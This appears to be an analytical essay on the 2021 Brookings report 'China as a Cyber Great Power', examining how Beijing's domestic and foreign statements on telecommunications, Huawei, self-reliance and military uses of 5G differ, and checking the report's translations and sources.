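# "China as a 'Cyber Great Power'": the 2021 Brookings report by Rush Doshi and co-authors on Beijing's two voices in telecommunications

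## The report, its sources and the phrase "cyber great power"

*China as a "Cyber Great Power"* is a report on Chinese telecommunications policy by Rush Doshi, Emily de La Bruyère, Nathan Picarsic and John Ferguson, published in April 2021 by the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. The authors compare what Chinese officials, companies and scholars tell foreigners about telecommunications with what they tell each other, and infer Beijing's real aims from the difference, which they call China's "two voices". Foreign audiences hear about free markets, openness and cooperation. Domestic audiences hear that the market cannot supply the technology China most needs, that foreign equipment is a danger, and that states compete to control networks and the technical standards behind them (agreed specifications that let equipment from different makers work together).

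The report grew out of the dispute over Huawei, a Chinese company that makes equipment for mobile networks, including fifth-generation (5G) networks, which have been in commercial use since about 2019. By 2020 the United States had restricted Huawei on security grounds, and Britain decided that year to do the same. Chinese diplomats replied that these governments were breaking the market rules they claimed to champion. Much of the report responds to those diplomats.

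Doshi directed the Brookings China Strategy Initiative. De La Bruyère and Picarsic had founded Horizon Advisory, a consultancy that works from Chinese-language documents, and were senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Ferguson was a Harvard student and former Brookings intern. The four finished the report before Doshi entered government. By the launch event on April 28, he was at the National Security Council, according to the moderator, Michael O'Hanlon (Brookings, *Examining China's Telecommunications Ambitions*, 2021).

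The US State Department and the Institute for War and Peace Reporting paid for the research, so one of the governments in the dispute helped fund it. The report's web page, Brookings' *China as a 'cyber great power'*, links to translations into eleven languages, from Arabic to Vietnamese, but not Chinese. At the launch, Picarsic spoke of competing with China over "narrative" and suggested that reports like this one might contribute. The report was meant to persuade foreign audiences as well as inform them. That doesn't make its quotations wrong, and anyone who reads Chinese can check them using the endnotes.

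The report opens with Doshi and colleagues' account of how Huawei asked a prominent Western periodical in 2020 to publish ten articles in its support. The proposed themes included Huawei's respect for intellectual property, the good its subsidies did for the world, its faith in market competition and its independence, as an employee-owned firm, from the Chinese government. Huawei offered its scientists and staff for interviews, suggested some outside voices, and asked to review the text before publication. The account is based on emails between the periodical's advisory service and writers it hoped to hire for the job, but the report does not name the periodical or reproduce the emails. Doshi and colleagues concede that large companies everywhere try to shape their coverage, but they are struck by how closely Huawei's themes match the government's. The story is good evidence of what Huawei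 wanted foreigners to read, but it is not evidence that anyone in Beijing wrote the list of themes.

### How the authors sampled the two voices

For the outward voice, Doshi and colleagues rely mainly on diplomatic statements and Foreign Ministry spokespersons' remarks at regular press conferences. For the domestic voice, they use speeches and articles by Xi Jinping, China's president and party leader, and by other senior officials, along with dozens of journals tied to the party, to ministries such as the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and to the People's Liberation Army. They include the journals because Xi is unlikely to discuss a particular technology in detail, and senior officials avoid sensitive subjects since outsiders watch what they say. Government statements also tend to record policy that has already formed, while academic and company authors may show where it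 is heading.

The report then weighs each source by who wrote it, who published it, and how far its argument echoes other Chinese strategic writing. Xi's own words rank highest. De La Bruyère describes the same procedure, in almost the same words, in her essay for *Navigating China's Growing Digital Influence* (2021), a journal roundtable with Kania and colleagues. The first two criteria are ordinary source criticism. The third is more awkward because it gives less weight to dissenters, such as a Chinese economist who thinks the talk of a contest overblown, and so makes the collection look more unanimous than the debate was. The report does grant that officials and scholars in China differ, but its note on method gives no number of articles read, no rule for choosing the journals and no estimate of how many writers disagreed, so readers cannot judge how typical the quoted passages are.

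"China as a 'Cyber Great Power'" often calls the domestic voice "internal", which can mislead because none of the material was leaked. The report uses only open sources: state news agencies, party newspapers, and journals that anyone with a database subscription can search. O'Hanlon told the launch audience that Chinese people speaking to each other perhaps reveal more of their real intentions. That may be true, but an official writing for a party journal may also repeat the leader's slogan to please superiors.

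A bigger problem is that the two samples differ in genre as well as audience. A spokesperson answers a reporter's question in a few sentences, usually about something another government has just done. Xi, addressing a party conference, sets goals and urges officials to work harder. An author writing about 5G in a defense journal sets out to argue that it has military uses. These texts would sound different even if they all had the same readers. Some of the differences that the report attributes to audience may therefore come from genre, and its design cannot separate the two.

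A matched comparison would hold the kind of text fixed and change only the audience. The cleanest way is to compare the Chinese and English versions of one document that the Chinese state issued in both languages. One could also compare Xi's remarks on networks at an international conference with a domestic speech from the same year, or Foreign Ministry press conferences with those that the industry ministry holds for the Chinese press.

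Every government talks differently to its customers and to its own planners, so a comparison with another country would be useful. Kevin McGuiness, who wrote a companion paper with Doshi on the history of telecommunications, gave an American example at the launch: the United States cut undersea cables in the Spanish-American War after promising to leave communications out of such conflicts. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether the gap between China's two voices is unusually wide or typical of the difference between diplomats and defense writers in any country.

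### The slogan

Xi put forward the goal of 网络强国 (*wangluo qiangguo*), translated here as "cyber great power", on February 27, 2014. He did so at the first meeting of the Central Leading Group for Cybersecurity and Informatization, a new party body which he headed. ("Informatization" is the party's word for spreading information technology through the economy and government.) In its simplest sense, the slogan means that China, already a *wangluo daguo* (a big network country) with more internet users than any other, should become a *qiangguo*, a strong one.

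Xi's *Build China into a Cyberpower* (2014), the official English version of the speech, lists what a cyber great power needs: "exclusive and powerful" technologies, good infrastructure, a strong information economy, information services, a thriving online culture, trained people, and exchanges with other countries. Xi also calls for healthy public opinion online and ties the plan to the party's two centenary goals, for 2021 and 2049. De La Bruyère quotes a tighter definition from Ni Guangnan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who asks for clear strategy, advanced technology, leading industry, and offense combined with defense. In 2019, Ni thought China was big but not yet powerful by that definition.

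The phrase has since come to cover domestic governance, ideology, security, economic development and competition over global internet rules, according to DigiChina's *Lexicon*, a glossary from a translation project at Stanford University. In 2017 *Qiushi*, the party's leading journal of theory, published a long article on the slogan by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *China's Strategic Thinking on Building Power in Cyberspace*, by Triolo and Webster, introduced it to English readers. The article warned that a party unable to get over the hurdle of the internet could not stay in power for long. Doshi and colleagues cite the article for its aim of gaining more influence over global internet governance, but their chapter on the slogan leaves out this warning, which tilts their reading toward ambition abroad. A government could use the slogan because it fears losing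 control at home or because it wants to lead the world order, and China's probably has both motives.

Party writers also attach *qiangguo* to many other nouns. DigiChina lists manufacturing, trade, transportation, talent, steel, branding, culture, sports and soccer, and traces the usage back to Deng Xiaoping, who spoke of a socialist *qiangguo* in 1979. Since the word is applied even to soccer, it is little evidence by itself of a sweeping ambition. The report has better evidence in how officials describe the goal. Chen Zhaoxiong, then a deputy minister of industry and information technology, wrote in 2017 of a contest among major countries for leadership in cyberspace, and Xi has presented the information revolution as China's chance to make up for having missed the industrial one.

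The Chinese term can be read in several ways, so its interpretation depends partly on the English translation. DigiChina mostly prefers "cyber superpower" because its editors think officials are measuring China against the United States. The editors admit that Chinese has a separate word for superpower and that a 2016 commentary refers to Western cyber *qiangguo* in the plural. They consider "cyber great power" the best alternative and reject "strong cyber country" as too weak. China Media Project's *Strong Cyber Power*, an entry in a dictionary of party language, stays closer to the literal sense and explains the slogan mainly as a drive for self-reliance.

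The Brookings authors did not fully agree on the translation, and they mention in an endnote that at least one of them prefers "network great power". That is de La Bruyère, who argues in the roundtable essay that Chinese writers mean something wider than English readers hear in "cyber". Those writers also use the term for factories, logistics and the flow of goods, and they compare the internet to steam power and electricity. DigiChina sees less of a difficulty, because *wangluo* is about as vague as "cyber".

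### Counting the phrase

Doshi and his colleagues write that the phrase "cyber great power" appears in the title of almost every major speech on networks that Xi has given to a domestic audience since 2014, but they found it only once in six years of remarks by Foreign Ministry spokespersons. To them, this suggests that Beijing intentionally tones down talk of its ambitions to avoid alarming foreigners.

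The claim about titles is roughly right, but several of the "titles" are headlines that state media put on their accounts of a speech. In the report's endnotes, the phrase appears in the headlines of accounts of the February 2014, October 2016 and April 2018 speeches. It is not in the title of the April 2016 speech, which the report quotes more than any other. Xi does use the phrase in the body of that speech, where DigiChina's *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* translates it as "strong cyber country strategy".

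The count of spokespersons' remarks has no baseline for comparison. Doshi and his co-authors searched for the Chinese phrase in the Oriprobe database, but they do not report how many press conferences the search covered, how often anyone asked about China's internet strategy, or how often a comparable slogan came up. If spokespersons hardly ever mention the manufacturing *qiangguo* either, a single hit in six years may only reflect the nature of their job. A search for Chinese characters also cannot show how the ministry handles the phrase in English, where the best evidence of softening is found.

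### The same slogan in Chinese and English

Foreigners could read about the ambition in English from the evening of the founding meeting, when the state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi's wish to "build our country into a cyber power" in *Xi Jinping leads Internet security group* (2014). The line appeared a day later in *China announces new cybersecurity push* (2014) in The Tech, the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two weeks after that, Lu (2014), a research fellow at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, explained it in *China's First Step Towards Becoming A Cyber Power*, on an English-language site about US-China relations.

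The official English text of the speech has the slogan in its title and appears in *The Governance of China*, the collection of Xi's speeches that the state publishes for foreign readers. The official wording is also forceful. Where Doshi and colleagues translate that China must have "its own technology", the official version uses "exclusive".

Xi also used the phrase in front of foreign guests at China's World Internet Conference in December 2015. "China as a 'Cyber Great Power'" quotes this speech as proof that the ambition is global. It acknowledges in an endnote that Xi and Wang Huning, a member of the party's top committee, have used the slogan at the conference at least twice, though in far less detail than at home and not recently. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing voices the ambition only to domestic audiences.

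Yet the English text of that same speech supports their argument, and they don't use it. Xi said in Chinese that China would pursue its cyber great power strategy, but the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has "national cyber development strategy". The ministry did the same in 2017, when it and the internet regulator published a strategy for international cooperation in cyberspace. In the ministry's bilingual text, *网络空间国际合作战略* (2017), one Chinese sentence names strategies for becoming a cyber great power, for informatization and for big data. The English translation keeps the last two more or less intact but changes the first to "cyber development". The ministry's separate English edition, *International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace* (2017), uses the milder phrase twice in its conclusion.

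Unlike the phrase count, this comparison uses the Chinese and English versions of a single ministry document. The English version softens one phrase in a sentence but keeps the force of the phrases around it, which is hard to explain as an accident.

Official English versions of Xi's speech of April 20, 2018, to a national conference on cybersecurity and informatization disagree. The state broadcaster's report, Gao and Hu's *Xi outlines blueprint to develop China's strength in cyberspace*, reduced the slogan "cyber great power" to "strength in cyberspace". It kept Xi's call for breakthroughs in core technologies, meaning basic products such as chips that other products depend on, and his line that there is no national security without cybersecurity. It dropped the passage on military-civil fusion, China's policy of developing military and civilian technology together. DigiChina, which translated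 Xinhua's much longer Chinese summary as *Xi Jinping's April 20 Speech* (2018), remarked that the English summaries in state media "provide scant detail".

So far this supports Doshi and colleagues, but the full text was not public in Chinese either. Gao and Hu also claimed in their report that China led the world in 5G, supercomputers and quantum communication. Editors under orders to hide China's ambitions from foreigners would probably not have printed those claims.

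The official English text of the speech's main points, China Daily's *Enhance Cyber Capabilities Through Innovation* (2018), is much fuller. Despite its bland title, it uses both "cyberpower" and "cyberpower strategy", and it includes the military-civil passage, with its mention of the relation between "market and battlefield".

A newer translation of another part of the same speech, Xi's *Redouble Our Efforts to Strengthen Cyber Capabilities* (2018), reverses the pattern. It comes from a volume of selected works that China Daily put online in July 2025. The goal is no longer "cyberpower" but a country "with strong cyber capabilities". However, the text also includes a passage missing from both Xinhua's 2018 Chinese summary and the English main points, in which Xi names "readiness for both offensive and defensive operations" and "full command of cyberspace" as ultimate goals. Searching for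 the slogan would make this text seem the more reticent of the two, although a foreign general would learn far more from it.

| English text | Occasion | Rendering of *wangluo qiangguo* |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | Founding meeting, February 2014 | "cyber power" |
| Xi, official translation | Founding meeting, February 2014 | "cyberpower" |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | World Internet Conference, December 2015 | "national cyber development strategy" |
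| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Cooperation strategy, March 2017 | "cyber development" |
| Gao and Hu | National conference, April 2018 | "strength in cyberspace" |
| China Daily, main points | National conference, April 2018 | "cyberpower" |
| Xi, text online in 2025 | National conference, April 2018 | "strong cyber capabilities" |

The translations differ more by publisher than by year. Both Foreign Ministry texts soften the slogan, while the earlier official translations of Xi's speeches keep it. This looks more like a diplomatic choice of words than a state-wide policy of concealment. The 2025 volume of Xi's collected works complicates this reading because it also uses the milder wording. Caution may explain the change, or the translators may have wanted to be accurate. "Strong cyber capabilities" is arguably closer to the plain meaning of *qiangguo* than "superpower" is, and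 it would suit a slogan that party writers also use for steel and soccer.

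## Dependence on foreign technology and the role of markets

On July 14, 2020, the British government announced a ban on buying new Huawei equipment for the country's 5G networks. Hua Chunying, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied the next day that Britain had acted without solid evidence and had "blatantly violated the market economy principles and free trade rules". She also asked whether anyone could still trust the British market to be open, fair and non-discriminatory, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2020*. On July 16, Gao Feng, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson, accused Britain of breaching World Trade Organization rules, according to JSChina's *China opposes Britain's exclusion of Chinese 5G companies* (2020).

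Doshi and colleagues contrast these remarks with a speech Xi gave to a domestic audience in April 2016. Xi said that foreign control of core technology was China's "biggest hidden danger" and that the state would have to plan and invest to remove it. The authors conclude that Beijing urges foreigners to follow the market while warning its own people that the market can't supply the most important technology.

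### What Xi asked for in 2016

An (2017) recalled in *Xi's guidance focuses push on internet* that ten experts, entrepreneurs and officials gave suggestions at a conference on cybersecurity and informatization. Xi told the conference that China had four of the world's ten leading internet companies but was far behind in core technology. He compared an internet company that relied on foreigners for its key components to a house built on someone else's foundation, which might collapse at the first blow however big and beautiful it was.

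Xi counted three kinds of technology as core: basic and general-purpose technology, "asymmetric" technology that gives its owner a special edge, and cutting-edge or disruptive technology. He said China stood at the same starting line as foreign countries in these areas, which is hard to reconcile with his remark a few paragraphs earlier that China's biggest gap was in core technology. Doshi and colleagues infer that Xi defines core technology partly by China's chance of leading in it. He may simply have been encouraging his listeners, since he told them to aim high in the next sentence.

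Xi wanted what the authors rightly call industrial policy: more people and money for research, with a roadmap, a timetable and a list of tasks. He admitted that the money already spent had produced little because too much had gone to the wrong places. He also complained that Chinese companies did not work together as Microsoft and Intel did. He liked the idea of an alliance for high-end chips, and of publishing a list of needed projects that any capable team, state-owned or private, could take on.

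Doshi and his co-authors stress that Xi gave the speech seven months before Donald Trump's election and about two years before the trade war. Xi had already called for "indigenous innovation", meaning technology developed at home, in February 2014. China therefore did not adopt this goal in response to Trump or his administration's restrictions on Huawei.

Xi's warnings about dependence on foreign technology date back further than the report shows. In March 2013 he told a meeting of scientists that core technology "cannot be bought with money", in a translation by Strider, a business-intelligence company. He said that everyone had wanted to sell China technology when it was weak, but now nobody would, for fear of making it stronger. The early date rules out Trump as the cause of Xi's push for self-reliance, but not foreign restrictions in general. According to China Leadership Monitor, a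 journal on Chinese politics, Chinese leaders since Deng have worried that the United States and its allies would act to stop China's rise. The timing alone doesn't show whether Xi wanted self-reliance out of fear or ambition.

The trade dispute did lead Xi to emphasize homegrown technology more. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center of Development Priorities* (2018) traces the theme through his speeches on the internet and finds that the emphasis increased in April 2018, as the dispute escalated. On a tour of high-tech companies soon afterward, Xi praised what China had achieved in isolation during the Cold War.

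Others made the same argument, including Chen Zhaoxiong, the deputy industry minister, who wrote in 2019 that money and the market had not brought China the core technology of an operating system. He concluded that China had to innovate at home and build a "safe and controllable" system, one that foreigners could not cut off or exploit.

Doshi and colleagues cite two articles that apply this to 5G. In one, published in 2020, scholars at Shanxi University call for "top-level design" and financial support from the state, because such industries take a long time and a lot of money to develop. People in many countries make the same case for subsidizing expensive new industries. The article's title also presents it as a study of how Chinese high-tech industries should respond to trade frictions, so it can't support the claim that the policy came first.

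The other article, from a 2017 issue of the ministry-affiliated journal *Communications World*, supposedly urges the government to coordinate operators in a national 5G trial. Its translated title in the endnote is "The UK Launches a High-Profile 5G Strategy, Intends to Become a Global Leader", so the government in the quoted sentence may be Britain's.

### Checking the quotations

DigiChina publishes the whole 2016 speech in Chinese, with an English translation by Rogier Creemers of Leiden University. Most of the report's quotations match the speech well, including the "hidden danger", the house metaphor and the demand for a roadmap. A few do not match it, or are less certain than they look.

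| Chinese | Doshi and colleagues | DigiChina |
|---|---|---|
| 得人者兴,失人者崩 | "the winners will rejoice and the losers will collapse" | "Those who win over the people thrive, those who lose the people collapse" |
| 市场换不来核心技术 | "market exchange cannot bring us core technologies" | "Market exchange does not bring core technology" |
| "杀手锏"技术 | "'assassin's mace' technology" | "'trump card' technology" |
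| 从跟跑并跑到并跑领跑 | "from running behind others to running ahead of others and leading" | "from running at their heels to running abreast with or even ahead" |

The line about winners and losers appears to be a mistranslation. Doshi and colleagues present it as Xi's verdict on the contest for cyberspace, at the end of a paragraph on the Opium Wars and the missed industrial revolution. The only sentence in the speech that resembles it is a classical saying about winning people over, which opens Xi's passage on recruitment. He then says that competition in cyberspace is ultimately competition for talent, and turns to pay, hiring rules and the brain drain. The character 兴 means "thrive" here, but it is also part of the everyday word for "happy", which may explain the report's "rejoice". Without their most dramatic line, Doshi and colleagues can still use Xi's remarks on the industrial revolution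 to show that he thinks competitively.

More of their argument depends on the sentence about markets. They quote it in their list of main findings as Xi's explicit statement that China cannot leave its networks to market forces. But the verb 换 means "exchange", so the sentence can also mean that China can't get core technology by trading away access to its market. China tried this for decades, letting foreign companies in and hoping to get their technology in return. On this reading, Xi was complaining that this bargain had failed, not judging free markets.

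Neither English version is conclusive, but the grammar favors reading it as a complaint. Xi goes on to say that money can't buy core technology either, so market access and money seem to be two things China has offered for it in vain. His 2013 remarks also fit this reading, since he blamed foreigners for refusing to sell. Chen's 2019 sentence seems to echo Xi's and has the same ambiguity. It even mentions failing to "digest" and "absorb" technology, which is how Chinese officials talk about learning from imports.

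Xi asks for industrial policy at length elsewhere in the speech, so the claim that he supports it still holds. The claim that he rejected markets in principle is weaker, because he also wants companies to lead research and development, and he asks the government to reduce their burdens, protect intellectual property and stop dominant firms from abusing their position. He says research should end in "market products", a phrase that the report does quote.

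The translation "assassin's mace" affects the tone. The Chinese word once named a weapon, and Western writers on China's military favor the literal translation, but people also use the word for any winning move. An official translation of a later speech by Xi refers instead to technologies that give China "a decisive advantage". In a report about Huawei, "assassin's mace" sounds more sinister than "trump card". Doshi and colleagues also make Xi's hope for the race slightly bolder than it was by leaving out the stage of running level with others.

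Two endnotes need correcting. The report says Hua called America's market principles a "fig leaf", but the source it cites is a press conference by her colleague Zhao Lijian. It also attributes Xi's call to climb to the "strategic commanding heights" to his 2015 speech at the World Internet Conference, but the words are in the 2016 speech. The second error matters because Xi gave the 2015 speech in front of foreign guests. If the endnote were right, he would have announced his industrial policy to the foreign audience from which Beijing was supposedly hiding it.

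### What the speech says about openness

Doshi and colleagues report that Xi looked for a "middle ground" between one camp that wanted to do without foreign technology and another that wanted to build on the work of foreign giants. He thought both had a point but went too far. The authors quote his promise not to reject any new technology and his view that China could learn how far behind it was only by competing with the best.

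Their summary of what followed is narrower than the original. Xi sorted technologies into four groups:

- those that China could import, provided they were secure and controllable
- those it could import, absorb and improve
- those it could develop together with others
- those it had to create by itself

"China as a 'Cyber Great Power'" includes only two of the four approaches in its "middle ground" passage: absorbing foreign technology and developing technology independently. The condition about control appears later, in the chapter on security. Joint development, the most cooperative of the four, does not appear.

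Doshi and his co-authors trim another passage in the same way. To show that Beijing backs its companies abroad, they quote Xi's call for internet firms to "go global" and join the Belt and Road, China's program of overseas infrastructure. An ellipsis replaces a clause that DigiChina translates as "deepen international Internet exchange and collaboration", and the quotation stops just before Xi welcomes foreign internet companies that obey Chinese law. They should have included the welcome, because openness is supposed to belong to Beijing's outward voice and here Xi was promoting it at home. They could still fairly have called it hollow, since obeying Chinese law is a big condition in a country that blocks Google and Facebook.

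### Whether the two messages conflict

The Chinese state discussed its goal of self-reliance openly in English. China Daily's *XI Stresses Science and Technology* (2016) mentioned Xi's call for a breakthrough in internet technology nine days after the speech. Five weeks later, Xinhua's *President Xi says China faces major science, technology 'bottleneck'* (2016) quoted him at another conference saying that China's core technologies in key fields were still "under others' control". The official English text of that second speech, China Daily's *Build China into a World Leader in Science and Technology* (2021), admits that China lags far behind in advanced materials and has to import them.

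The reporting became blunter in 2018. The United States had just acted against ZTE, another Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and People's Daily's *Positive internet power* (2018) concluded in English that China "must spare no efforts" to achieve breakthroughs. Days later, Zhang's *President: Strive for high-tech self-reliance* (2018) reported that Xi, visiting an optical communications company, said the country should always fully master its important core technologies. A foreign official who read only China Daily would have known what Xi wanted. Spokespersons did not mention this goal when they defended Huawei, but they were answering questions about foreign bans.

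A country can consistently seek to make chips at home and sell 5G equipment abroad, and many want to do both. According to the Brookings transcript of the launch event, De La Bruyère's own first recommendation to American policymakers was an industrial policy to deal with "really critical dependencies" on foreign inputs, which is much of what Xi had urged for China.

The real conflict is over principle. Hua said that excluding a supplier because of its nationality broke the rules of a market economy, which goes further than asking Britain to buy from Huawei. Xi's sorting of technologies requires China to exclude suppliers on that basis wherever it decides that a foreign product is not controllable or that China must have its own. A government can hold both positions only if it thinks the rule binds others and not itself. Chinese diplomats accuse Washington of the same double standard, which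 doesn't show that either Hua's or Xi's statement was a lie.

### Asymmetric dependence

Doshi and his co-authors argue that China wants to depend less on others while others depend more on China, a point they develop more fully at the launch than in the report. De La Bruyère called this "asymmetric independence". Beijing would secure its own supply chains and send companies like Huawei abroad, until it could threaten other countries' supplies or networks without facing the same threat in return. If that is the plan, the two messages work together, because talk of open markets keeps attracting foreign customers while China prepares to stop relying on foreign technology.

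Picarsic traced the idea of asymmetry to the early 1980s and the policy phrase "two markets, two resources", which he says treats the foreign market as an opportunity and the domestic one as something to protect. Xi described those decades differently in 2020, saying that China had grown by relying on foreign markets and raw materials and now needed to rely more on domestic demand. If Xi is right, asymmetry is a newer aim, or at least one that China was far from achieving.

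The report offers little evidence for its theory. Doshi and colleagues write that Xi "has yet to address" whether China's global ambitions create the same dangerous dependence in other countries. He had already addressed it in *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*, a speech to the party's economic commission in April 2020 that was published in Chinese that autumn. In it, Xi calls for more import substitution "across the board" and for China to strengthen its lead in industries including communications equipment. He then says China should make international production chains more dependent on it. The report does not cite this speech, which is the best support for its theory.

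Xi also gives a reason in the passage, but the English translation from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gets it backward. In that version, China would gain a deterrent "based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners". In the original Chinese, the aim is to deter foreigners from cutting off supply to China. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains this correctly in the introduction to its own translation, Xi (2020), saying that foreign dependence is meant to discourage trade wars. Xi therefore presented the aim as defensive, and later in the speech he opposes turning supply chains into weapons. But the deterrent only works if China can do real damage by cutting others off, so a country that buys Chinese networks has reason to worry whatever the motive.

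The official English version of Xi's text (2021) keeps "import substitution across the board" and the deterrent against foreign cutoffs. But where the Chinese refers to other countries' dependence on China, the English refers to China's deeper "involvement in global industrial chains". The translators hid China's wish for others to depend on it more, but not its wish to depend less on them. A difference in genre can't explain this change, because both texts are versions of one document, as with the Foreign Ministry's softened translations of "cyber great power". The change is therefore stronger evidence of two voices than the contrast between Xi's speech and Hua's press conference.

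The asymmetry in economic data is milder than the theory might suggest. About 15 percent of China's production depended on global supply chains in 2020, down from about 21 percent in the mid-2000s, years before Xi took office, according to *U.S.-China Economic Interdependence Has Shifted, Not Disappeared*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University research center. The American figure was under 10 percent, although American consumers relied heavily on foreign inputs that increasingly involved China. Beijing Review (2025) reported that global dependence on China for intermediate goods, the parts and materials that go into other products, was 16 percent in 2023, compared with 15 percent for North America. These economy-wide averages can hide reliance on a single part that has no other supplier.

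### Chinese substitution and the limits on Huawei

China has kept to the policy. In August 2020, Xi, in *Speech at the Symposium of Experts in Economic and Social Fields*, called for less reliance on foreign markets but promised continued opening, including to American companies. Xi (2024), in *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*, similarly called for both more self-sufficiency in science and technology and a leading Chinese role in international cooperation. This April, an opinion article in Nikkei Asia (2026) still used his 2013 words about holding core technology in one's own hands to explain his aims.

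Results have varied by industry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Bilateral and China's External Economic and Trade Relations* (2023), a report to the US Congress, called electric vehicles a "rare example" of China reaching its goal. In semiconductors, American-led export restrictions in late 2022 exposed how much China still needed foreign suppliers. Seven years after Xi's speech, the commission found that Chinese firms were still struggling to replace advanced chips, though they were improving.

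Trump's executive order of May 2019 effectively shut Huawei's equipment out of the American market, Mai and Lee reported in the South China Morning Post. European governments took different approaches. In July 2020, France was encouraging operators to avoid Huawei without banning it, and Italy was considering whether to exclude it from the core of a 5G network, according to press reports collected by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, in *China resorts to drastic measures while the EU is lost for words*. The European Union had a common "toolbox" of 5G security measures.

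Britain went further. Its purchase ban took effect at the end of 2020, and operators must also remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs protested against these terms.

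## Network security and the military uses of 5G

On December 11, 2020, a Reuters reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying about new American moves against Huawei and the state-owned operator China Telecom. She replied that "promoting national security" was "such a lame excuse" for oppressing Chinese companies (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on December 11, 2020*, 2020). Xi had been telling domestic audiences since 2014 that there is no national security without cybersecurity. In 2016 he wanted China to make sure that foreign technology was "secure and controllable" before letting it in.

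Doshi and colleagues find the same worry among less prominent figures. In 2015 a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences warned that China relied on Western chips and operating systems, and that Western countries were exploiting their lead in technology to spy and attack. The researcher wrote that without controllable core technology, China was building an "unprotected network". In 2020, researchers at a center under the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, wrote that 5G security affected both public safety and military interests.

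The most direct inconsistency in the report is between Xi's and Hua's positions on foreign suppliers. Xi says China may keep them out of its networks because they might be dangerous, but Hua says other governments may not exclude Chinese suppliers for the same reason.

Hua's full answer is more careful than the two words Doshi and colleagues quote in their summary. She did not deny that equipment can be used for spying, but said Huawei had built more than 1,500 networks in over 170 countries without a scandal like the one Edward Snowden exposed in the United States. She added that nobody had produced evidence of a back door and that Huawei would sign an agreement not to install one. She called an American law requiring companies to hand over user data "such a big 'backdoor'". Two months earlier, her colleague Zhao Lijian had suggested that Washington opposed Huawei because it feared losing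 its own back door into other countries' networks. So Beijing does tell foreigners that a supplier's nationality matters for security, at least for American suppliers.

A Chinese official could sincerely believe that American equipment is dangerous and Huawei's is safe, but the difference in the standard of proof is harder to defend. Hua wanted evidence that Huawei had done something wrong. Xi's test is only whether China can control the technology, so a foreign supplier can fail it without having done anything wrong. By that standard, Britain needed no proof against Huawei either. This weakens Beijing's complaint, but it doesn't show that Huawei's equipment is unsafe.

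### Military interest in 5G

Doshi and colleagues then make a stronger claim, that Beijing might see commercial networks as a way to project power abroad. They state it more strongly in some places than others, writing at the start of the chapter that Chinese discussions suggest foreign concerns are "well justified" and a page later that the concerns "might not be misplaced". According to the Brookings transcript of the launch event, de La Bruyère called the strategy "bigger than spying" and said that such networks could support "kinetic operations", meaning the use of physical force.

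The claim combines two ideas that need different evidence. The report has plenty of evidence that China's military wants to use 5G, as it would any good communications technology, but very little that China plans to exploit the networks its companies sell to other countries.

The report's most authoritative source is Xi, who made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. In April 2018 he called cybersecurity and informatization the "key field and frontier field" for this strategy. The state therefore wants the military and companies to develop these technologies together, but the quotation does not describe what the military would do with networks abroad.

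Doshi and colleagues thought Xi was unlikely to use more aggressive language in public. But in the fuller text of the same speech, which China Daily put online in 2025, he calls for readiness to attack as well as defend. This is better evidence of offensive aims in cyberspace than anything in the chapter. Still, a military can attack a network by hacking it, whoever made the equipment. The words "both offensive and defensive" in the chapter's title come from a 2020 article about protecting Chinese culture from Western influence.

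Researchers at the Academy of Military Science are the next most authoritative sources. In a three-page article in the journal *National Defense* in 2019, three of them wrote that 5G could connect weapons, sensors and command posts across land, sea, air and space, run military robots, and carry encrypted messages on the battlefield. In 2020 other researchers at the academy added logistics to the list of uses. These articles are good evidence that people close to the military took 5G seriously.

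The 2019 article calls for a 5G strategy "for defeating the enemy", which Doshi and colleagues interpret as a sign of "offensive ends". But every army plans to defeat its enemy, even when defending its own territory. The article also urges China to build 5G with a close connection between "peacetime and wartime", which suggests that civilian networks should be ready for military use. This is a reason to consider China's own 5G network partly military, but it doesn't show what China would do with a network in a foreign buyer's country.

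The chapter also makes this evidence look broader than it is. Doshi and colleagues introduce the 2019 article twice, attributing it first to "researchers" and a page later to "military officers and permanent faculty". They also introduce the logistics article twice, so a reader who skips the endnotes could easily count four articles instead of two.

Qin An, director of the China Institute of Cyberspace Strategy, argued in 2016 that China was unlikely to have separate information systems for military and civilian use. Qin favored combining resources because China would struggle to match the world's best systems. Duan Weilun, who worked for the equipment maker Datang Telecom, wanted the military to adopt homegrown 5G technology on a large scale, which Datang stood to benefit from. Both were writing about what China should build for itself.

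Only one of the texts comes close to the claim about networks abroad. Wang Feng, general manager of China Telecom's cloud computing branch, wrote in 2019 that once 5G "is deployed globally", it would perform as well as military communication systems or better, and military terminals could use it directly as a backup. Doshi and colleagues take this to mean that 5G could support Chinese forces around the world. It could, but Wang does not say in the passage who would build the networks. Soldiers could send encrypted messages over a foreign network as ordinary customers, without a back door or Chinese equipment. The title of Wang's article also presents military-civil fusion as a theme for stock market investors, which is another reason not to read the article as a military plan.

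Some of Wang's wording also appears in other texts that the report quotes:

| Text | Use of 5G | Description of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Academy of Military Science, 2019 | Terminals "can directly use 5G communication networks for encrypted data communication" | "wide coverage, high speed, and strongly compatible" |
| Wang Feng, 2019 | Terminals "can also directly use 5G communication networks for encrypted data communication" | "integrated air-ground backup communication capabilities" |
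| Sun Bolin, 2020 | 5G "could completely paralyze the opponent's command and control system" | An "integrated air-ground" network with wide coverage, fast transmission and "strong compatibility" |

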